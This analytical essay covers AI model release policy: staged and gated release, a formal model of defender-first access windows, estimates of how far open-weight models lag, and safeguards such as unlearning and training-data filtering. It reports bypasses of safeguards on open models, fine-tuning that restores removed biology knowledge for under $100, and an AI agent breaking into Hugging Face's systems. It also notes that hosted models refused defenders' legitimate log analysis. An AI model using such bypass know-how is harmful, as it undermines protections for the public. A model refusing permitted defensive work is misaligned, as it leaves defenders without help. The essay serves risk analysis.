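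The partners found many flaws with Mythos. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced within two weeks that it had found and patched 271, and Anthropic said in May that its first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Repairs went much more slowly. The security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that, by September, the finders had disclosed only 10 per cent of the flaws to the software's maintainers, and that the maintainers had fixed less than 1 per cent. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed 1 per cent of 10,000, so Garrity must have been counting a larger or different set. Human experts still had to confirm each flaw and write the repair, and Mythos could produce reports faster than they could handle them. Mythos also rated about 90 per cent of its finds as highly severe, while maintainers rated nearer 60 per cent that way.

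Bloomberg News reported that a few members of a private Discord chat group gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day it was announced, with the help of details from a data breach at another company, Mercor. This happened faster than the LLaMA leak but was much less serious, because the intruders got access to the hosted model but not a copy of its weights.

Choosing recipients also had political consequences. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access, but European banks without access were less pleased, and the French company Mistral AI began work on a model for them. Anthropic turned down a request from a member of a Chinese think tank. The US National Security Agency used Mythos although its parent department had blacklisted Anthropic. Governments care about who a company allows to defend themselves with its model, and anyone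 the company refuses has a reason to pay for a substitute.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Separate programs called classifiers check whether each request to Fable 5 concerns hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If it does, a less capable model, Claude Opus, answers instead. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5. A novelist therefore gets nearly the full benefit of the model through Fable 5, while a hospital's security team may need to apply for Mythos 5.

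Anthropic has kept this arrangement except for a short interruption in June, when a US export directive led it to take both models offline. It released new versions of both in September and again in November. The split has therefore become a lasting difference in what two groups of users may do, rather than a stage on the way to full release. It also meant that the general public did not have to wait for the security work to be finished.

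The arrangement has problems that are harder to see than a leak. The classifiers may mistakenly send a biology teacher's harmless question to the weaker model or a well-disguised dangerous request to the stronger one. The arrangement also doesn't work for downloadable weights, because users could run the model without the classifiers. To give the public a safer downloadable model than it gives defenders, a developer would have to give each group different weights.

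### Did Moonshot stage Kimi K3?

Moonshot did something like this when it reduced the hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. The limit on capability was the same for everyone who received the model. Moonshot also gave no vetted group access before the public download, whereas Z.AI gave one early access to GLM-5.3.

It is less clear whether Moonshot deliberately withheld the weights while it learned from hosted use. A gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights would not show this, since a company may need time to prepare the files or want to sell access first. GPT-2 is a better standard for staged release because OpenAI commissioned studies between stages and said in advance that the results could change its plan. On the available evidence, Kimi K3 is an example of graded capability and should not count as a test of staged release.

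### What uncontrolled cases can show

Each of these developers released its model in only one way, so nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published GPT-2 all at once in 2019, or if Anthropic had given everyone access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. When little harm follows a cautious release, the caution may have worked, the model may never have been much use to criminals, or investigators may have missed the harm.

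Later events sometimes help to separate these explanations. If delaying GPT-2 had prevented a lot of fake news, fake news should have increased after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model. Widespread misuse did not follow, which is evidence against the delay having prevented much, although a supporter could reply that detection research had prepared people by then. The LLaMA leak provides similar evidence, because it removed access restrictions that Meta had meant to keep. The reported harm was minor, but some could easily have gone unnoticed because it is hard to tell which model wrote a piece of spam.

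Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. This is a little too strong, because a year without a catastrophe is some evidence, though weak when catastrophes are rare. Suppose someone thinks an open model is equally likely to be harmless or to have a one-in-five chance of causing a serious incident each year. After a year with no known incident, they should lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50 per cent to about 44 if investigators would notice every incident, but only to about 47 if they would notice half. A year without known incidents would be much stronger evidence about common harms such as spam, provided that someone was looking for them. A developer worried about rare disasters can learn more by testing the model before release, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models.

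Cases without a comparison group are better at showing how a restriction on release can fail than how often it does. One leak shows that a gated download can become public within a week, and one replication shows that a small team could match a withheld model in six months. Leaks that people announce on a message board are also more likely to be recorded than a quiet theft by an intelligence agency, so a gate with no known leak may still have failed.

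Project Glasswing could provide better evidence, because its participants can count the flaws they find and repair. Researchers could also compare later attacks on software that the partners checked with attacks on similar software that nobody checked. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose partners with important software and large security teams, both of which would affect how often attackers succeed.

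## When does delaying the release of weights reduce misuse?

Delaying the release of a model's weights can postpone harm from attackers who would have used them. It can also prevent some harm by giving defenders time to fix the weaknesses those attackers would have exploited. The postponement ends when the weights are released, so the case for a temporary delay depends mostly on how much defenders get done before then, and also on whether attackers can get the same capability elsewhere.

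### The parallel with software flaws

OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, and publishes the details once the maker has had time to patch it. Publishing immediately would show attackers how to break into unpatched programs.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined how far the case for disclosing software flaws applies to AI. Disclosure works well for software because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely, and reaches most users through automatic updates. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy doesn't protect anyone for long.

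In other fields, publication can help attackers without giving defenders a quick fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Publishing methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either country protect its own.

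Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much misuse of AI is more like these cases than like a software flaw, because it exploits people's habits. For example, criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Nobody can patch the habit of recognising people by their voices, and an automatic detector would have to listen to everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only the effects on security, not the scientific and economic benefits of openness.

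The lack of a good defence makes release more dangerous, but it also makes a short delay less useful. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody can prepare a defence within six months, a six-month delay only postpones the danger. A developer worried about this has a reason to withhold the weights for much longer. Temporary delay makes most sense for hacking, where defenders who find a flaw before attackers do can fix it permanently.

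Even for hacking, the parallel is weaker than it was in 2020. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes for Firefox before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases this way, using about $1,000 of computing for each. A user only had to load a malicious page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. A program to help defenders therefore has to last until users have installed the patches, since a patch that Mozilla has published but not yet delivered may help attackers more than users.

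### Whom a delay affects

Shevlane and Dafoe observed that the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, skilled enough to use what is published but unable to have produced it themselves. For weights, these are mainly people who could not afford to train the model. An intelligence agency with its own model gains little, and so does someone who can't run the weights.

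Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this idea into equations. They compare four policies for a model that could help both attackers and defenders:

- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the model or restricts who can have it, with no plan to publish the weights.
- **A defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model at once, and the public gets the weights on a later date.
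- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately, with default protections such as training to refuse harmful requests.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately with few protections.

Commey divides attackers into two groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute if they cannot get the model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easily available. The defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations.

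Each group looking for a substitute finds one at a certain rate. A rate of 2 a year, for example, means an average wait of six months. If a group has several separate routes, such as theft, training its own model, buying access through an intermediary, or downloading a rival's weights, their rates add up. The rates in Commey's baseline are illustrative assumptions. They are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers (an average wait of about 12.6 months) and 0.70 for defenders (about 17 months).

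Attackers would plausibly be faster, since they can steal weights or use false accounts, which a volunteer who maintains free software generally won't do. Commey also describes a case in which a developer's restrictions hindered a defender. After an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial hosted models. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the analysis with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The case shows that such delays happen, but not how common or long they are, because nobody has compared the models under equal conditions or established how quickly a provider could have granted an exemption.

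The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−rate × *t*). Immediate release gives the capability to everyone who would otherwise still lack it, so this chance is also the share of the capability that release adds. One year after release, that share is about 0.39 for sophisticated attackers (e^(−0.95)) and about 0.50 for defenders (e^(−0.70)). It is close to 1 for opportunistic attackers, because their rate is near zero.

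By these numbers, withholding the weights hinders opportunistic attackers most, and defenders slightly more than sophisticated attackers. The delay could prevent a good deal of harm by amateurs even if hostile states get the capability anyway, as people who want weights published often say they will. How much harm it prevents depends on how many amateurs there are and how much damage they can do, neither of which can be inferred from Commey's rates.

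The comparison between defenders and sophisticated attackers is also fragile, because it assumes that the capability is equally useful to both. Release would add more for the attackers at one year if the capability were more than about 1.3 times as useful to them, or if defenders found substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, and release adds 3.7 times as much for the attackers.

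The estimated effect of a delay also depends on the date at which it is measured. After three months, release has added 0.79 of the capability for sophisticated attackers and 0.84 for defenders, so a delay would still keep most of it from both. After two years, the figures are 0.15 and 0.25. Two people who accept the same rates may therefore disagree about whether withholding works because one is thinking about the next few months and the other about the next few years.

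### Will defenders be ready in time?

A defender-first window gives defenders an exclusive advantage only if they deploy protection before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *s* the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *t* the length of the window in years.

The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval d*u*, at a time *u* after the window opens, is *m* × e^(−*mu*) × d*u*. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−*su*). Commey treats the two events as independent, so the chance of both is the product, *m* × e^(−(*m* + *s*)*u*) × d*u*. Adding up these chances over the whole window, from 0 to *t*, gives:

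Chance of a head start = *m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The fraction *m* / (*m* + *s*) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if there were no public release. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes by the end of the window. If defenders take six months on average (*m* = 2), attackers have Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, and the window lasts six months, the fraction is 0.68 and the expression in brackets is 0.77, so their product is about 52 per cent.

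| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average time to a substitute | Length of window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (*m* = 2) | 12.6 months (*s* = 0.95) | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months (*m* = 2) | 6 months (*s* = 2) | 6 months | 43% |
| 6 months (*m* = 2) | 12.6 months (*s* = 0.95) | 12 months | 64% |
| 3 months (*m* = 4) | 12.6 months (*s* = 0.95) | 6 months | 74% |
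| 24 months (*m* = 0.5) | 3 months (*s* = 4) | 12 months | 11% |

Doubling the length of the window raises the chance from 52 to 64 per cent, but doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 74 per cent. A developer may therefore achieve more by paying for engineers to write and test patches than by waiting another six months. In the bottom row, which is one of Commey's own examples, even an endless window would give a chance of only one in nine. Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 is somewhat faster than the rate in most of the table and would give a chance of about 60 per cent for a six-month window.

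The formula describes one representative deployment, but defenders vary widely, as the uneven pace of repairs in Project Glasswing showed. A window could be long enough for a browser company with a large security team and almost useless to the volunteers who maintain a neglected piece of free software. Commey accounts for this separately, by asking what share of the defenders who need protection the programme covers.

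More people looking for flaws could also slow each repair. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws that came to light in October 2026 and the reported strain on people who respond to attacks. Lambert's best guess was that more people and money were going into repairs behind the scenes, and that the strain "seems like the system working". A rise in disclosed flaws is ambiguous evidence, because successful defenders disclose flaws too. The time between finding a flaw and getting the patch to users would be more informative.

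### When is it better to release?

In a simplified version, Commey assumes that harm rises in proportion to attackers' capability. Controlled access then prevents a share *r* / (*r* + *s*) of the harm that sophisticated attackers would do after an immediate release, where *r* is the discount rate, which determines how much less a future harm counts than a present one. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, controlled access prevents about 27 per cent of this harm if *s* is 0.95, and about 15 per cent if *s* is 2.

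Release also helps defenders and brings benefits such as privacy and competition, but it leads to opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. Release is better if the net benefit of these effects exceeds the harm that controlled access would prevent. Faster substitution makes this condition easier to meet, so there may be a rate of substitution above which release is the better policy.

Such a rate may not exist. If opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses outweigh the benefits of release, controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Release is better if its benefits are large enough, even when those attackers would never find a substitute. Commey shows that the threshold normally falls when independent defenders are more productive, for example because they know software and languages that a central team would miss.

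The estimated benefit of a delay depends heavily on the discount rate. At 0.35, harm a year from now counts for about 70 per cent of the same harm today. That could be reasonable if newer models soon make the capability obsolete. At 0.05, controlled access would prevent only 5 per cent of the discounted harm from sophisticated attackers, because a delay of about a year is short compared with the long period after it. Commey uses 0.35 in every simulation, so the simulations don't show how much their results depend on the rate.

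In the simulations, harm rises more than proportionally as attackers' advantage grows. With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years gives the highest welfare, followed closely by safeguarded open weights, then controlled access, then minimally restricted weights. The window leads safeguarded weights by 0.045 units of welfare, compared with a median lead of 0.227 for the winning policy across the main set of simulations. The best length is also close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation.

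Commey then ran 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. Controlled access was best in only 2.5 per cent of the cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. The attackers' substitute rate made less difference. Controlled access was best in 25.3 per cent of the cases where attackers were slowest relative to defenders, and in 12.9 per cent where they were fastest.

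These percentages depend on which combinations of inputs Commey chose to try, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. With narrower input ranges, controlled access won 7.7 per cent of cases. With wider ranges, it won 32.3 per cent, almost level with safeguarded open weights. The simulations are good evidence that no policy wins under all reasonable assumptions, but very weak evidence about which one a developer should choose.

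The good results for safeguarded weights also depend on the safeguards working against casual users. Commey's baseline assumes that they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, although sophisticated attackers can remove them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, GLM's developer, but SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 also suggests weak safeguards. Releasing such models may be closer to Commey's option of minimally restricted weights, which came last at the baseline.

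### What the equations leave out

Commey assumes that the selected defenders never leak the model. This is optimistic when they hold the weights, as the LLaMA leak showed. A rough correction is to treat a leak as one more route for attackers and add its rate to *s*. If a leak occurs every two years on average, the chance of a head start falls from 52 per cent to about 48 per cent. This understates the damage, because a public leak also gives the model to the opportunistic attackers, whom the formula leaves out. Letting defenders use a hosted model instead of sending them the weights would avoid most of this risk.

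In the equations, a group also either has a substitute or lacks one. In practice, a model may be good at finding flaws but poor at carrying out a whole attack. Commey's calculations give an attacker the same chance of finding a substitute every month, although that chance would probably rise as other developers catch up.

Above all, nobody has measured the main inputs. Commey lists six missing quantities, including how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders take to get a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from attackers who can act only after a public release. A developer that says a delay will protect people is making a claim about these quantities, even if it hasn't tried to estimate them.

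The equations also assume that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But when a rival developer publishes comparable weights, both can download them on the same day.

### When rivals publish their weights

There is better evidence about rivals than about the other routes to a substitute, because anyone can test published weights and compare them with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, released in June, with those of closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months,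 compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, so the result shows more about the models' relative skill than about their chances against a well-defended company.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag using a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on the index, matched the scores that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had reported an average lag of four months in general ability.

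*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a shorter estimate for general ability. Raschka counts the days back from the public release of a model's weights to the first day that a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. This gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the figure was 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The 64-day figure is more useful for judging a delay, since it measures how long people had to wait for downloadable weights at that level.

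These estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities, and they also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so scores on them may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, selected defenders could have had more time than the public release dates suggest.

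A defender-first window effectively ends when a rival publishes weights with the same capability. Suppose defenders take six months on average to deploy protection, and attackers can get the capability only from the rival's weights. The chance that defenders finish first is then 30 per cent if the rival lags by 64 days, 49 per cent if it lags by four months, and 69 per cent if it lags by seven. Any other route available to attackers would lower these figures. If a developer planned a year-long window, withholding its weights after the rival's release would give defenders no further head start, although the developer may have other reasons to keep them private.

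Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April, gives some idea of how long defenders have before open-weight models catch up. Fasano and colleagues wrote in late September that models with similar capabilities had arrived, and named GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had released in August. By that measure, the Glasswing partners would have had four or five months. Barry's index places GLM-5.3 lower, at about the level of closed models from early 2026, counting back from its release. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identifies Moonshot's model as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated attacks. Moonshot published those weights in November, which suggests that the partners had closer to seven months. Mozilla could repair hundreds of flaws in either period, but most other maintainers needed longer.

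The value of a delay also depends on how capable the other downloadable models are. Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December, four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo scored 323 on the general index that Raschka used, and Kimi scored 337. If Amazon had waited another six months, an attacker who could run Kimi would have lost little, while an organisation unwilling to use a Chinese model would have lost more. Moonshot's decision to release Kimi mattered more, because no other downloadable model had reached Kimi's score. Ergo might still have some particular skill that Kimi lacks, so a developer should check whether another downloadable model matches its own in the specific capability that worries it.

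A rival's weights may also be hard to use. Commey reports that Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, far more than an amateur would own. But other companies can host published weights and sell access. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it tested. These figures use advertised prices and cover only the model, but they suggest that opportunistic attackers would not need their own data centre.

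Shevlane and Dafoe thought that a researcher deciding whether to publish should not take into account the likelihood that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If everyone takes it into account, everyone publishes, and each can truthfully say that their decision made little difference. They suggested asking "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question is useful for a group of developers who could agree to wait, or for a government that can influence several of them, but less helpful to a single developer whose rivals have already published, as OpenAI's had by the time it released the full GPT-2.

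## Can weights or code be released with the dangerous parts left out?

A developer can hold back a component, such as the training code or data, or publish weights that lack a dangerous ability. Holding back components does little to stop someone who already has capable weights. Removing an ability works better, particularly when it depends on specialised facts. In recent tests, however, researchers with the right data could restore much of the missing ability for less than $100 of computing.

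### What someone with the weights still needs

Özcan and colleagues point out that people who have the weights can repurpose a model without its original training code and data. They need only a fine-tuning program and some examples. Free programs already exist for models of a familiar design, so withholding the developer's own fine-tuning tools does little to hinder misuse.

Withholding tools would matter more for a model with an unusual design. Evo 2, a biology model from the Arc Institute and its partners, does not use the standard transformer architecture, so ordinary fine-tuning programs would need adapting to it. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues spared others that work by publishing the training code along with the weights in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Had they withheld the code, a misuser would have needed more skill or time. GovAI's *Coding Agents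 Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI coding assistants are reducing the skill required, so this barrier is probably getting weaker.

Keeping the training data private also achieves little if the model has already learned the dangerous material, because the weights contain what it learned. Getting data is a real obstacle only when the model has not learned a subject and a misuser has to train it on that subject.

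A developer could instead withhold some of the weights. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so no outsider has a complete copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of 16 unsolved problems, warns that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion. Nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hide. The two computers must also communicate for every token, which slows the model down. The user still depends on the developer's server, so a split deployment would be of little use to a hospital that wanted the weights in order to be independent.

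### What code is worth without weights

Someone with the code but not the weights has to pay for training. Brixi and colleagues estimate that training the largest Evo 2, which has 40 billion weights, took 2.25 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumes $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip and a speed that works out at about 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour. At those rates, repeating the Evo 2 run would take 1.9 million chip-hours and cost about $7.5 million. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $120 million. Each figure covers one successful run and excludes the cost of staff and failed attempts.

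Published code is therefore almost useless to an amateur, but it can save a well-funded group many failed attempts. For example, Brixi and colleagues found that training on long stretches of raw DNA from complex organisms gave poor results, because most of that DNA lies outside genes, so they changed the mix of training data. Anyone who copies their code and data avoids the mistake. The students who replicated GPT-2 benefited similarly from another group's code once Google had supplied the computing power.

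A group with enough computing power to train a model from scratch can also restore any dangerous material the developer removed from the training data, and safeguards in the published weights won't affect the new model. Withholding training code therefore mainly slows down companies and states, which are also the most likely to have engineers who can manage without it.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

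Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves its knowledge in place. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel count thousands of altered models on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

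Unlearning is an attempt to remove the dangerous knowledge itself from a model. The developer collects a "forget" set of texts on the dangerous subject and a "retain" set of ordinary texts. As a model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. The developer fine-tunes the model so that its activations become useless on the forget texts but stay much the same on the retain texts. One method, RMU, pushes the activations for forget texts towards a random pattern, while another, circuit breaking, pushes them in a direction unrelated to their original one.

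After unlearning, a model does badly on questions about the subject, but further fine-tuning quickly brings the knowledge back, probably because unlearning disrupts the model's access to the knowledge without erasing it. Fine-tuning can even undo the protection by accident. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that circuit breaking soon stopped working when they fine-tuned a model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, as a company with no interest in weapons might do.

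Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the model resist such changes. In a typical version, a simulated attacker alters the weights or activations to bring the unwanted ability back. The training program measures how far the attack succeeded, adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective, and checks that ordinary abilities survive. It repeats this many times. The model becomes resistant to the attacks its developer thought of, but a real attacker can try something else.

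Developers of these methods often report that the methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the methods do much worse when other researchers test them, with the best withstanding around several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples. Methods that withstand more fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Petropoulos and colleagues accept these criticisms but think it "far too early to dismiss" the approach. That is a fair reason to fund more research, but a developer deciding on a release today should not rely on these methods.

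### Deep Ignorance

Filtering the training data is meant to stop a model from learning the dangerous material at all. The best-known test is by O'Brien and colleagues, who work at organisations including EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text, and removed documents on dangerous biology from the data for some of them. Their full filter has two stages:

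1. A program searches every document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents about risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these words stay in the training data. More than 90 per cent of documents pass at this stage.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The program removes those that score above a threshold, so a harmless article that mentions pathogens can stay.

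Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main part of training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with WMDP-Bio, which asks multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, so they dropped questions that models could guess and added a test in which the model never saw the answers side by side. On that harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

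When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material, the models also showed substantial resistance to learning it over 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the unlearning methods withstood. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

However, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of 10,000 steps costs only about $50, and that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands, but they think getting the data would be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for material on an actual weapon, which should be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the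 text they had filtered out, which is a sensible safeguard. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle data is.

Filtering also failed in several ways:

- **Information in the question:** When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant scientific abstract with a question, filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this in an unaltered model, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information.
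- **False information:** Training on deliberately wrong biology gave no convincing extra protection, and sometimes raised a model's score on the dangerous subject.
- **Bad behaviour:** Removing offensive text does not reliably make a model harder to turn offensive, or stop it from trying to comply with harmful requests.

Filtering fails when the model is given the missing information, but this may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model. But a novice may not know which papers to look for or how to combine them. Casper and colleagues know of no test that compares a large model lacking the dangerous knowledge with one that has it when both can search the web during a complex task. Such a test would show whether filtering still helps when misusers let the model do the research.

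O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering fails against bad behaviour because a model needs no particular facts to insult someone or comply with a harmful request. Precise scientific knowledge comes from relatively few documents, so a developer has a better chance of removing them. Even for science, though, their test measured only knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project, and their models were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

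### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 is a more realistic case, because biologists use it. It predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next token, and it can estimate the effects of mutations or write new sequences. Brixi and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion letters from all the main branches of life, but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants). They kept viruses that infect bacteria.

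The exclusion worked on Evo 2 as published. The model was poor at predicting the excluded viruses' DNA, its estimates of how mutations affect their proteins were unrelated to laboratory results, and the human viral proteins it generated were effectively random. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might get round the exclusion.

Two groups tested this in 2025. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. They then tested whether it could predict which mutations would help the virus that causes Covid-19, which was not among the 110, to escape antibodies. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from about 0.5 to 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8. A misuser who wanted this ability would therefore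 do better with the specialised tool, although a general model might help with many tasks that Black and colleagues did not test. They left some details out of their paper and made their code available only on request.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on some viruses quickly improved its predictions for closely related ones, but much less so for more distant relatives. The published model's activations also already contained some useful information about viruses excluded from its training data, perhaps because patterns from other organisms also apply to them. Leaving out the data had hidden part of the model's ability to make predictions about these viruses without preventing it. Wei and colleagues add that the recovered predictive ability was still modest, and that their findings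 do not show a real-world threat at present.

Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much ability the exclusion had removed. Maiwald and colleagues measured this effect in smaller models by training matched pairs, with and without viral proteins in the data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, and larger models lost more, but performance on other proteins barely changed. Most of the loss was on one family of viruses, and for some families it was close to zero. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest.

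The results are worse than those of *Deep Ignorance* partly because the data is easier to get. Public databases offer genetic sequences already in the form the model needs, so a misuser doesn't have to pay experts to write or select documents. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of Black's co-authors, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but opposed posting it anonymously. Restricting access to new and especially dangerous data could do more than leaving it out of any one model, but it would not help with sequences that thousands of people have already downloaded.

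GovAI concludes that excluding data slows or deters misusers but does not block them. It also hinders useful research, since a model that understands viruses could help design vaccines. A virologist with computing skills can restore the missing ability for about the same price as a misuser can. Excluding data holds back people without those skills the longest, whatever their intentions.

### Suppressing a subject throughout training

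More recently, researchers have tried to make filtered models harder to retrain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents most related to medicine, up to a fifth of all the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

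Researchers measured how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion weights, a model needed 100,000 tokens with filtering alone and 2.1 million, about 20 times as many, with both filtering and suppression. For a model a ninth of that size, adding suppression only tripled the requirement. Applying RMU, an unlearning method, after training never raised the requirement to more than about one and a half times that of filtering alone.

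If the ratio keeps growing with size, suppression could become a serious obstacle for large models. But 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of what the model read in training, and anyone with the medical text could process that much with little compute. The larger model's general language ability barely changed, but its performance on biology questions fell more than with filtering alone. This would matter to a developer who wanted to remove knowledge of pathogens and still sell the model to biologists.

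### Which abilities can a developer leave out?

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering lasts better when it covers a whole scientific field than when it covers a narrow topic. But a wider filter also removes more of what honest users want. Tse and colleagues write that researchers have not yet established which training material produces which abilities, so a developer may remove a lot of text and still leave the dangerous ability intact.

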